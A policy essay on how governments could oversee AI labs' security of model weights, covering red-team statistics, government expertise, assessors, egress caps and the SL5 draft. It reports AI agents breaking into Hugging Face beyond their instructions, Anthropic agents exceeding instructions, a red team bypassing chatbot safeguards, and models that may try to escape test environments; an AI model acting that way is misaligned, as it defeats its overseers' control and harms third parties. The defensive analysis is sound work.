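A lab that withstands three test attacks may still have poor defences. If testers could break in six times out of ten, the lab would still pass all three tests about 6% of the time. Even 30 failed attempts don't rule out a risk that would worry anyone who thinks a theft could be catastrophic. Bank tests use only a few scenarios every few years, and a nuclear plant has had at most two NRC-run exercises per inspection, so the results for a single bank or plant prove little statistically.

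A regulator can get a tighter estimate by pooling results across plants. Mock attackers defeated two of the 33 nuclear defences in 2025, or 6%, and the corresponding upper bound is about 18%. But this is an average, so one plant could have very poor defences even if many others have good ones, and an attacker with a choice would look for that plant.

The formula also assumes the attempts are independent. Ten phishing emails that fail against the same hardware keys count as roughly one test, because they all meet the same defence. To learn more, the team has to try different routes, such as a forgotten server, a contractor's account or a bribed employee. A team that tries three of RAND's 38 attack vectors and fails has learned almost nothing about the other 35.

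Above all, a test result holds only for attackers no better than the testers. A test in which ten people attack a lab for 12 weeks would take 120 person-weeks. A single SL4 operation, as RAND describes it, takes 100 specialists a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, which is more than 40 times as much. Those attackers can also draw on a state's resources. A commercial red team can imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but if it fails to break in, that is only weak evidence that an intelligence agency would fail too. A government team might imitate an agency better, and Mitch and colleagues include government penetration tests in the strictest regime they sketch for AI labs.

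The NRC's approach at least makes this limit explicit, because the regulator specifies which attacker the test represents. A rule that only required an AI lab to "pass a red-team test" wouldn't specify the attacker, so the lab could hire a weak team. Results also go out of date when systems change, so a lab that rebuilds its servers in March can't rely on a test from January.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If the testers copy the weights even once, attackers of similar ability can too, whatever defences the lab had planned. The lab also learns which route the testers took, and a second team can check whether the repair works.

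## Where can a government get the expertise it lacks?

A government that wants to check how AI labs protect their models can hire experts, use what its intelligence agencies know, adopt standards that industry helps write, or send in outside assessors. Whichever it chooses, it needs at least a few experts of its own, because somebody has to judge whether a standard is strict enough or an assessor did a good job.

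Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that the United States has enough of these people. They took the most popular proposals for regulating AI and asked whether the necessary technology exists and whether any agency could carry them out. Three of the proposals matter here:

- **Disclosure:** The agency has to know which information to ask for and be able to verify the answers.
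- **Licensing:** The agency has to define standards that suit very different uses of AI, then supervise the firms that hold a licence.
- **Auditing:** Auditors need uniform criteria. No agency was well placed or funded to do the audits itself, and it is hard to make sure that outside auditors are independent and accurate.

Their essay covers every kind of harm from AI, and some of these difficulties are smaller for security. Experts disagree about what makes a model fair, and some definitions of fairness contradict each other, but everyone agrees on what it means for a thief to have copied the weights. Their question about who in government would do the work still applies to security.

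### Hiring experts

Many of the American government's AI specialists work in a small Commerce Department office that tests new models. The office, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one, apparently because it counts a loan that adds $5 million a year. The British institute has roughly 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer says this is more than three times CAISSI's staff, so CAISSI probably has about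 30 people.

Neither body can order a lab to do anything, unlike the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act through its AI Office.

The British institute still finds flaws in AI companies' models. In the spring of 2026, its red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and extract hacking tips. The team reports the flaws it finds to the companies, which try to fix them. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI.

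CAISI also has well-regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the rest of the government doesn't have to listen to them. CAISI's specialists seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Trump administration blocked it with export controls, but Transformer's account suggests their findings had little influence on the decision.

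Both institutes are best known for testing models, but checking a lab's defences takes different skills. Someone who can get a chatbot to give hacking tips may not know how to find a forgotten copy of a model's weights. The government would also have to recruit people who have built or defended large computer networks.

AI experts are expensive to hire. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that experts who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal salaries stop at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies pay even for average AI talent, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

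The government can raise this limit. To recruit investment and engineering specialists for its critical minerals programmes, the Trump administration allowed basic pay of up to $400,000 in as many as 400 posts, according to the federal personnel office's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent and Critical Minerals*. The law allows 800 such posts, so there may be room for some in AI security.

At $400,000 each, twenty specialists would cost $8 million a year in basic pay. If five labs trained the most capable models, that would be four specialists per lab. The figures debated for CAISI are much larger because they cover more work. IFP, a think tank, estimated that everything the government has asked the centre to do would cost up to $84 million a year, including $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsors a bill that would give the centre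 $20 million a year, but he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the government couldn't afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and that pay limits would probably prevent it anyway. This is a good objection to a large permanent staff, but it has little force against a team of twenty. The institute suggests arrangements for borrowing outside experts quickly in a crisis. These arrangements would help the government find out what happened after a theft of model weights, but they wouldn't help it check a lab's defences beforehand. Many of the borrowed experts would also come from the labs.

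The best argument for an in-house team is that there are few labs to watch. Four specialists assigned to a single lab could get to know its systems much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors get to know the reactors at the plants where they are stationed. If an engineer opened a new connection to the servers that hold the model weights, the specialists would understand why, and they could ask about it that week.

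But a team this small is vulnerable to departures. If two of the four took jobs at the lab, the government would lose half of what it knew about the place. Inspectors who see the same engineers every day, and might like to work with them later, may also become reluctant to criticise them. Moving inspectors between labs would reduce this reluctance, but they would have to learn how each new lab works.

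Politics can also drive experts away. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because it realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The people who know most about labs have usually worked at one, so a government that excludes them will struggle to find expertise even if it pays well.

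CAISSI stopped publishing its test results that summer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had since been asked to report informally to the White House. Closer ties to the White House could bring the agency more money and attention. But if a president can quietly overrule the experts, nobody outside can tell whether an approval reflects the experts' opinion.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise now and decide later how strictly to regulate, because a capable institution takes a long time to create. This makes sense, but experts who have no rule to enforce are easy to cut, as CISA's chemical security staff were after CFATS lapsed. Winter and Bullock also recommend that labs report to the government, which would give the new staff work from the start.

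### Borrowing from the intelligence agencies

Even if a regulator's own staff understood a lab's systems perfectly, they might not know that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit one of the lab's engineers, but American intelligence agencies might. Since 2023 the NSA has had an AI Security Center, which publishes guidance, shares intelligence about threats and offers test attacks to companies in the defence industry.

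Mitch and colleagues distinguish three levels of information that such agencies could give labs. Strategic information covers whether a state is targeting AI labs and how hard it is trying. Operational information describes how a particular group of attackers works. Tactical information is technical detail, such as an internet address the attackers use, that helps a security team spot an intrusion the same day.

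One industry expert said in an interview that the government shares too much tactical information, which companies can often get for themselves, and too little that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. Interviewees also complained that some of the information was useless and that they had to deal with too many agencies. In a 2019 survey, fewer than one in five IT specialists whose organisations used threat intelligence named a government programme as their main source.

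Strategic information would be especially useful for a rule like the EU's code, which requires a lab to judge whether to expect attacks from intelligence agencies. Neither the lab nor the official who reviews its answer can judge this well from public reports.

Secrecy makes sharing difficult, but agencies have ways around it. Mitch and colleagues describe how they could handle a phishing campaign against AI labs:

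1. An intelligence agency writes a "tearline", a version of its report that leaves out the secret sources.
2. A single lead agency sends the tearline to the labs' security teams.
3. The labs search their systems for signs of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the labs' names and passes the results to the intelligence agencies.
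5. It sends further details to any lab that found something.

The third step matters most for regulation. If every lab answers, the government learns how many labs the attackers reached and which defences stopped them. Such data barely exist today. But a lab that missed the signs would report nothing, so the count would be too low.

The government could instead give security clearances to some of a lab's staff. They could then read the full report, but only in a secure room, and they couldn't discuss it with colleagues who had no clearance. Clearing a manager may not help much if the engineer who has to repair the system isn't cleared too.

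Government red teams could test whether a lab's defences would stop a foreign state. Some use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese or Russian operations. They can also test for longer than commercial teams, whose tests typically last two or three months. A CISA team once spent eight months testing a single federal agency. Government teams already test defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure for free.

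Government red teams don't have much capacity to spare. Military red teams have long had trouble finding and keeping staff, and CISA's red team lost people in early 2025. Labs may also hesitate to let a government team in, because it would see their trade secrets and might tell a regulator about their weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers work openly with the lab's defenders. The lab would learn a lot, but the exercise would be poor evidence of whether its defenders could catch a real intruder, since they would know what was coming. An intelligence agency also has a reason to keep its best methods to itself, since they would be less useful once the labs' security teams had seen them.

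The government could also help with vetting. A full security clearance involves a thorough background check and continued monitoring, but only American citizens can get one, and AI labs rely heavily on researchers born abroad. A lighter check would search government databases for a person's ties to foreign intelligence services, terrorism or serious crime, and tell the lab only whether the person passed. The government already screens port workers for criminal records and links to terrorism.

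Vetting has its own drawbacks. The agency that handles clearances has a large backlog, and an innocent person can lose a job because of an outdated record. The checks also reveal little about whether an engineer is careless or needs money, even though specialists expect bribery to be one of the ways methods leak.

Trump gave the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI policy in October 2026, when he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force has 120 days to report, and its charter reportedly covers whether labs should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One of its vice chairs is the head of the Office of Personnel Management, who oversees the higher pay limits, so the same group could propose both a reporting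 rule and the salaries of the people who would enforce it.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion. Some secrecy about how to break into a lab is unavoidable. But if officials reject a lab's defences on the basis of classified intelligence, the lab can't easily challenge the decision, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

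### Standards that industry helps to write

A regulator also needs requirements precise enough for engineers to follow and assessors to check. It could take many of them from existing standards. To see how many, Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five sets of published standards or guidance, including NIST's general catalogue of controls and the payment card standard.

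Several important measures appear to have no detailed standard. For instance, RAND recommends that a lab test its protected systems by running software inside them that repeatedly tries to steal the weights. It also recommends vetting investors and monitoring how people and programs use the weights. An official who wanted to require any of these measures would have to write the details herself or wait for someone else to.

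Some of the missing knowledge has to come from testing rather than from a committee. Confidential computing, for example, isolates data inside a chip so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. Newer AI chips have this feature, but in 2025 nobody had used it on the scale needed to train a leading model. Mitch and colleagues recommend large tests before anyone writes a standard, and pilot projects for the disputed limits on outgoing data.

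NIST normally publishes drafts and collects comments from anyone interested. This process is thorough but slow, as it was when NIST revised its password guidelines. NIST has begun experimenting with quick early drafts for AI standards, but a hasty draft may spread a practice before anyone knows whether it works.

The labs could be a faster source of expertise. Several of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that develops best practices for the safety and security of advanced models. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also joined the Coalition for Secure AI, which started work on open security standards in 2024.

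AI companies know best what is practical in a lab, but they could write a standard that they already meet. The electricity industry's rules had gaps even though a federal agency approved them. Mitch and colleagues expect that an AI industry body that certified its own members would set fairly lenient rules, because members could leave if the rules became too demanding. They also note that industry experts may pick cheap measures that work better than the elaborate ones a government would choose.

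Companies can also benefit from rules that are too strict. Guha and colleagues warn that some forms of AI regulation could protect powerful incumbents from competition. If a standard required every lab to build a special data centre, the biggest labs could afford it and a newcomer might not. An official who assumes that industry always wants weaker rules could miss this risk.

OpenAI's recent proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, shows how hard it can be to separate a company's expertise from its interests. It calls for common safety standards under which labs may pass certain levels of capability only if they have sufficient safeguards. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Under such a standard, a lab whose models predict text unusually well for their overall ability would reach the limits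 sooner than its competitors. OpenAI may still be right that perplexity is the best measure available, and it has published its own figures, which it considers commercially sensitive. It has also asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which suggests that it does not want an ignorant supervisor. Even so, officials need to understand the measure to judge the proposal on its merits.

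The electricity model, in which industry drafts a standard and the government approves it, would work for AI labs if the approving agency had staff who could spot what a draft left out. The agency could ask rival labs, insurers and academics to look for gaps, but it would still have to decide which of their criticisms were right.

### Outside assessors

Governments often leave inspections to private assessors, as the Pentagon has begun to do with its contractors. This gives governments access to specialists they couldn't hire themselves, and the inspected firms usually pay for the inspections.

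Approved assessors can miss serious weaknesses, as has happened in the payment card industry. Many shops that accept cards must have an approved company scan their systems for weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite a study by Rahaman, Wang and Yao, which found that some scanners did not reliably detect known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Looking for known flaws is one of the easiest parts of an assessment because a program can do it. Judging whether a lab's test environment would contain a model that was trying to escape is much harder.

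An assessor that depends on a lab's money also has a reason not to look too closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing a lab would cost an assessor $1 million in future profits because the lab would hire someone else next year. If the government discovered that the assessor had passed a lab with bad security, the fine and the lost business would cost it $10 million. An assessor that cared only about money would then be honest only if it expected more than a 10% chance of getting caught.

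The government can't count on thefts to expose bad assessments that often, because thefts may stay hidden. But if there were five labs and the government repeated one randomly chosen assessment a year, each assessor would face a 20% chance of being checked. That would be enough in this example, provided the government's own team could find what the assessor had missed. The government could also choose the assessors itself and charge the labs for them, so that a lab couldn't drop an assessor for being strict.

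Approval can still be slow when private assessors do the testing. Cloud companies need FedRAMP approval to sell to federal agencies. A company hires an accredited assessor to test its service, and officials review the results before approving it. Mitch and colleagues report that the programme struggled to keep up as more companies applied, and that some agencies used services without approval because the process took so long. There are too few AI labs to produce as many applications, but a lab may change its systems every few weeks. If each important change needed a new approval, even five labs could keep a small office very busy.

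A good assessment of an AI lab would probably need both ordinary security firms and organisations that evaluate AI models. Security firms know how to break into networks and review access lists, but few have had to contain a model that looks for its own way out. Organisations that evaluate models know more about that, but less about guarding buildings, securing servers and stopping spies. Assessors also lack a standard way to test how safely AI agents behave. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Similarly, finding a model still inside its test environment doesn't show whether it tried to escape.

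The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluators, but the labs can now restrict what evaluators see and stop using them at any time. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require leading AI companies to have a licensed auditor, and CAISSI would run the licensing scheme. The companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Having so few labs makes it easier for the government to know each one, but it also weakens the market for assessors. An assessor that specialises in AI labs would have only five possible clients, so losing one would seriously hurt its business. Few firms would invest in the necessary skills unless a law guaranteed them work.

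### How much of the objection remains?

Applied to AI labs, Guha and colleagues' argument is stronger for some kinds of rule than for others.

| Kind of rule | What the government must be able to do | Where it could get help | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ask for the right facts and verify them | A small expert staff; intelligence agencies | Legal power to see the evidence, in the United States |
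| Licensing | Set a standard in advance and supervise labs | NIST; industry drafts; a larger expert staff | Tested standards for the strongest defences |
| Auditing | Set criteria and make sure auditors are competent and independent | Security firms; AI evaluators; government red teams | Enough qualified assessors; staff to check their work |

Disclosure is the easiest to manage. A few specialists could decide what to ask five labs, and they could check the answers if a law gave them access to the labs. Guha and colleagues encourage policymakers to start with rules that inform the government, such as requirements to report harmful incidents. They also recommend looking for ways to oversee private auditors. They advise against creating a new super-agency for AI, but a team of twenty would be too small to count as one.

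Earlier doubts about auditing are partly out of date. Britain has since shown that a government can hire people whose tests the leading labs take seriously, though they test the models rather than the buildings and networks that protect them. Auditing basic security would be feasible sooner, because ordinary security firms already know how to check logins, copies of files and software fixes. A government that wanted assurance against foreign intelligence services would need its own red teams as well, and such teams are short of people.

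Their objection to licensing is the hardest to answer. If labs had to be able to resist the most capable states to get a licence, the government would need a standard for defences that nobody has tried at full scale. More staff could help the government test those defences, but it can't hire people who already know how well they work at that scale.

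## Which technical requirements could be set for AI labs now, and which should wait?

Governments could already require AI labs to use hardware keys for sensitive logins, limit and record access to model weights, have two people approve any copying of the weights, and isolate models during testing. Rules on secure chips and SL5 data centres should wait, because nobody has shown that these work at the scale of a leading lab. But such data centres take years to build, so labs would have to start planning them long before a rule could require them.

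### Two tests for a control

A control is ready for a binding rule if it meets two conditions. There should be evidence that it works, or an engineering reason to expect it to work that doesn't rest on a specialist's opinion alone. An inspector should also be able to check that the lab uses it. Forced password changes were easy to inspect but did little good. RAND's advice that labs put leak prevention ahead of other goals is sensible, but an inspector can't check a company's priorities.

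| Control | Why it should work | What an inspector can check | Ready for a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys for staff logins | Good data on multi-factor login; suitable keys also defeat fake websites | Settings of every account that can reach the weights | Yes |
| Few people and programs with access | Fewer targets for bribes and tricks | Access lists | Yes, without a fixed number |
| Two people to approve copying | A thief needs an accomplice | Whether one employee can make a copy alone | Yes |
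| Logs of access to weights | A lab can trace what a thief took | Whether the lab finds a test copy | Yes |
| Isolated test environments | A model can't use a connection that doesn't exist | Whether testers can get out | Yes, if the rule includes the test |
| Cap on outgoing data | Large files take a long time to leave | How long a dummy file takes | Only for some systems |
| Confidential computing | The chip shields data from the rest of the machine | Whether it is on, but not whether it would hold | No |
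| SL5 facilities | Expert judgement and government practice | Buildings, vetting, and tests by state red teams | No, but planning could start |

Some simple arithmetic supports limiting access. Assume, purely for illustration, that each person who can copy the weights has a 0.5% chance of stealing them in a given year, for money or under pressure. If 100 people can do it, the chance that at least one of them does is

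1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With ten people, the chance that at least one is willing to steal the weights is about 5%. If copying them takes two people, the chance that at least two of the ten are willing is only about 0.1%. The real risk is higher, because a spy who has recruited one employee may recruit another, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. An inspector can test for careless approval by having an employee ask to copy the weights for no good reason.

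A rule could require a lab to list every person and program with access and give a reason for each. It shouldn't fix the number of people, because a lab that trains models at three sites may need more than a lab with one.

Logs don't stop a theft, but without them a lab may never learn what the thief took. The lab has to keep them where the people they record can't alter them. Requiring labs to monitor all traffic in real time would go too far for now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the data volumes of AI. It also finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. These copies are portable, so a rule on access to weights has to cover them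 too.

Mitch and colleagues list other important controls that have no detailed standard. The gap matters more for some of them than for others:

- A team periodically tries to break in and take the weights. Officials could require this without a detailed standard, because the result is clear. The team either gets the weights or doesn't.
- The lab sets up decoys that nobody has a reason to open, so that any access to them suggests an intruder. These work best if few people know about them, and a published standard could make them easier to recognise.
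- The lab has four independent layers of security. An official would first have to define "independent", since two barriers that run the same software may share a flaw.

### A cap on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data has a clear engineering rationale, but it is hard to turn into a rule. If the weights take up W bytes and the connection carries r bits a second, copying them takes at least

t = 8W / r

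seconds, because a byte is eight bits. At 100 megabits a second, 2 terabytes of weights take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. An intruder who starts on Friday evening is done by Sunday afternoon. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes about 185 days.

The delay helps only if the lab notices the theft before it is complete. If drills show that a lab needs 30 days to spot a theft, the cap has to be below about 6 megabits a second, or about 1.5 if the thief can compress the file to a quarter of its size. If an intelligence agency can stay hidden for years, as RAND says state attackers often do, even 185 days may be too short.

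Serving customers also makes it harder to set a useful cap on outgoing data. A hypothetical model that sends 50 tokens a second to each of a million people, at four bytes per token, would put out 1.6 gigabits a second. A cap that allows this traffic would also let a thief copy the weights in under three hours. If the lab spread the service over 1,000 separately capped sites, an intruder at one site would need 116 days. But an intruder at all of them could copy a different thousandth of the file from each and would again need less than three hours.

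A low cap suits a store of weights that few systems use, but it is much harder to apply to a busy public service. This difference may partly explain why RAND's specialists disagree about whether caps are useful.

Even a perfect cap would not block many of the attack vectors on RAND's list, which Nevo reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A thief could still carry a disk out, find a less secure copy, bribe a researcher or train another model on the model's answers.

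Small files also get through a cap quickly. A 100-megabyte code repository, which might contain a lab's best training methods, would take about 13 minutes at 1 megabit a second. And a cap doesn't prevent anyone from tampering with the weights or misusing the model inside the lab.

Anthropic already limits outgoing data, but no existing standard covers such limits. Mitch and colleagues suggest interim guidelines until pilot projects lead to a standard. In the meantime, a government could require each lab to report how long it would take to transfer its weights out over its fastest connection and how long the lab took to notice a test theft. An inspector could verify both figures. A lab that could lose its weights in three hours but took 30 days to notice a test theft would struggle to show that its security was adequate.

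### The draft standard for SL5

Engineers and security specialists have begun to write down what a lab would need to defend itself against the most capable states, a level of protection called Security Level 5 (SL5). In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose technical group has about 100 members, published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. The group also plans to produce a roadmap for reaching SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

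The draft would change how a lab works from day to day:

- The network for developing models has no outside connections. Its sites communicate only over encrypted lines, each protected by two devices from different suppliers.
- The weights stay in enclaves, separate parts of that network that run only approved software. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has a physical limit on outgoing data, and anything too large for that limit leaves on encrypted disks.
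- The buildings follow many of the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against signals that leak from equipment.
- Staff go through one of five levels of vetting, depending on what they can reach. Critical operations on the most sensitive models need approval from two people.
- The chips protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or tampers with the hardware.

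No chip on the market fully meets the last requirement, which relies on confidential computing. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and that chip makers don't claim to defend against physical attacks. If a government required confidential computing today, a lab could switch it on and pass inspection without the protection the government wanted.

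The draft also lists unsolved problems. Moving data between sites on disks might make it impossible to train one model at several sites. Private vetting may be too weak without help from the government. Nobody can reliably screen training data for hidden attacks by a capable state. The draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specifically for that threat.

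The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a lab reach it within six months of deciding to. It has put the slowest work first, such as constructing buildings and getting chip makers to add security features. If a lab waits until it needs those features, the chip maker will have settled the design years earlier. The Security Industry Association (2026) advises data centre owners to involve security staff before they buy land or sign a lease, because a badly chosen site may need very expensive measures later.

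Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely to be built without government support. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and protect it from a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. He would start with small government-backed pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones. The government would own the full-size facilities, much as it owns its national laboratories.

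Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 in case models become important enough to national security, but he doesn't propose making labs adopt it right away. He leaves open whether a later government should require it, pay for it or leave it to the labs. No lab could meet a requirement to operate at SL5 today. Governments could feasibly require labs to plan for it, because a lab can say which chips, buildings and vetted staff it would need and how long each would take to get.

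Official American standards aren't ready either. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, is a NIST draft that was open for comment until 25 September. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) also lists presentations on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, and a framework from the government's own AI testing centre. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, warns that regulators have often adopted NIST's security publications as the standard they expect companies to meet. Labs therefore have a reason to take part in NIST's process now, and officials have a reason to check who wrote the details.

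### What the 2026 incidents say about the sorting

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can be used to check whether such rules would address a real failure. OpenAI was testing the models involved for hacking ability, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full risk.

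In *EFF to Lawmakers* (2026), Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, read the published investigations as showing that long-standing good practice, such as stronger isolation and monitoring, could have prevented or limited the incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) adds that the weaknesses involved included login details leaked online and previously unknown software flaws.

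| Safeguard | Would a rule have required it? | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A duty to "isolate" models would have been too vague; a duty to cut connections and test the result would have covered it | Probably |
| Monitoring | Yes, if the rule demanded live monitoring and a way to stop the run | Probably, if someone reacted in time |
| Protection of login details | A rule on staff keys would have missed details that programs use | For that weakness |
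| Prompt software fixes | Yes | Not against unknown flaws |

OpenAI had controls that were supposed to isolate the models. If the law had only required a lab to test dangerous models in an isolated environment, the company could have reported in good faith that it complied. A useful rule would also have required the company to have testers look for a way out of the environment before the tests began, and again after every important change. The testers might still have missed a flaw that nobody knew about, so the rule should also require live monitoring.

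A rule also can't rely on the model's good behaviour. To test how well a model can hack, a lab has to let it try, so the barriers have to be outside the model.

No binding American rule required any of these safeguards in July. OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and monitoring, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that teams can't continue their work until they meet the new requirements. In November OpenAI announced that an outside security firm, Cathedral, would help attack its defences using OpenAI's own models. This shows that a lab can improve its security without a law, but OpenAI did so after its models had broken into someone else's systems. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues mention many other incidents at American labs, and Business Today says Anthropic is also under scrutiny because its agents went beyond their instructions.

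Isolation and monitoring are a sound choice, because an inspector can test them and specialists recommended both long before July. The earlier recommendations matter because a missing safeguard is easier to identify after an accident.

### Who wants what

Mitch and colleagues sketch four ways to govern lab security, from government standards to self-regulation.

| Model | Who has to comply | Who checks | What happens to a lab that fails |
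|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | Developers of high-risk models, by law, with lighter duties for others | A new institute in the Commerce Department, and government red teams | Fines, suspended operations, publicity |
| SecureAI | Developers that want federal agencies to use their models | Accredited assessors and a federal office | Loss of permission to supply the government |
| FASSO | Labs that join an industry body | Assessors approved by that body | Loss of its certificate, publicity |
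| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | The labs | Nothing |

The government could introduce SecureAI quickly by adding it to its purchasing rules. SecureAI would require the equivalent of SL5 when a model handles secret intelligence and less for ordinary office work. A lab that found this too demanding could stop selling to the government. FASSO would rely on the labs' own experts and their concern for their reputation.

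SAFE-AI is the most detailed of the four and the only one that would bind every leading lab. It sorts developers by the computing power they use in training. Above 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have to write a security plan against state attackers, report continuously, and accept regular audits and test attacks by the government. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would have to meet a set of basic controls and pass a yearly audit. Below that, it would register its models and certify its own compliance with the basic controls.

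All the developers covered would report serious incidents within 72 hours and, every quarter, lesser incidents and how quickly they detect and respond to intrusions. A developer that failed an audit would first get time to fix the problem, for example 30 days for a critical failure. Fines would start at $100,000 for gaps in documentation. For critical violations, they would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2% of annual revenue. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would reach that limit, $400 million, after 78 days. The institute could also halt training until the lab had repaired its defences.

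These penalties are large enough to change what a lab does, but the requirements have two weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the basic controls could roughly match SL3. Read literally, that would require a university group that trained a small model to defend against crime syndicates. Mitch and colleagues' example of an outcome rule for the top tier is to "prevent" sophisticated states from getting at the weights, which even an SL5 system couldn't guarantee.

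Other proposals deal mostly with what models can do. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the Trump administration to screen new models for hacking and weapons abilities and to deny government contracts to companies whose models fail, as CNA reported. Under the group's proposal, Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The requirements would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power for frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Screening would identify which models would be dangerous if stolen, but wouldn't make them harder to steal.

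OpenAI supports binding rules within limits. In its June blueprint, it called for compulsory government evaluations of the most capable models but said the evaluators should not approve or block releases, according to TheZvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In the October document, OpenAI goes further on security and says governments should require developers, the companies that host models, and even users to secure the systems they control. It wants governments to adopt safeguards that already have consensus and strengthen them with experience. Supporting this is easier for a company that already has large security teams, but OpenAI's position still weakens the argument that any mandate would be unworkable.

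The Electronic Frontier Foundation's approach is narrower. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues want new laws to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with the public's security, and to focus on dangers already seen in the incidents. This approach suits test environments well, but it is less suited to theft by states because the public may never hear about a successful theft.

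Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident about regulation in general. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release advanced AI. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a single licensing agency could not cover every risk of such a general technology, and that licensing would concentrate too much power and invite political pressure. He thinks private organisations could do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

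Ball's criticism of the government's informal control over releases also supports clear rules. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026, he complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a lab must do to get approval. He expects officials to keep refusing until they have a standard that makes them feel safe, but he doubts they can write a good one soon because they have too few technical experts. A short list of security controls is much easier to write than a general definition of a safe model, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which models the public may use.

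### Report first, specify later?

Many people who doubt the government's expertise would have labs report on their security first and let officials prescribe controls later. The government would learn how labs protect their weights before telling them how to do it, and NIST and the SL5 Task Force would have time to finish their drafts. No legislature would have to repeal a control that turned out to be useless. The electric grid's rule on changing passwords is still in force even though NIST has rejected the practice, and the 2021 pipeline directive is an example of what can go wrong when an agency hurries.

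In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which covers the use of AI to automate AI research, Fist, Khan and colleagues also put transparency first. They want measures that have few downsides if the danger proves smaller than feared, don't penalise the more cautious labs, and don't create a system that a government or a few companies could misuse.

But if a foreign agency copies a lab's weights while the government waits, nobody can retrieve them, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule, even if it takes years. Reports may not produce the missing knowledge either. If every lab reports that it doesn't use confidential computing, the government still won't know whether it works, because somebody has to build it at full scale and attack it to find out.

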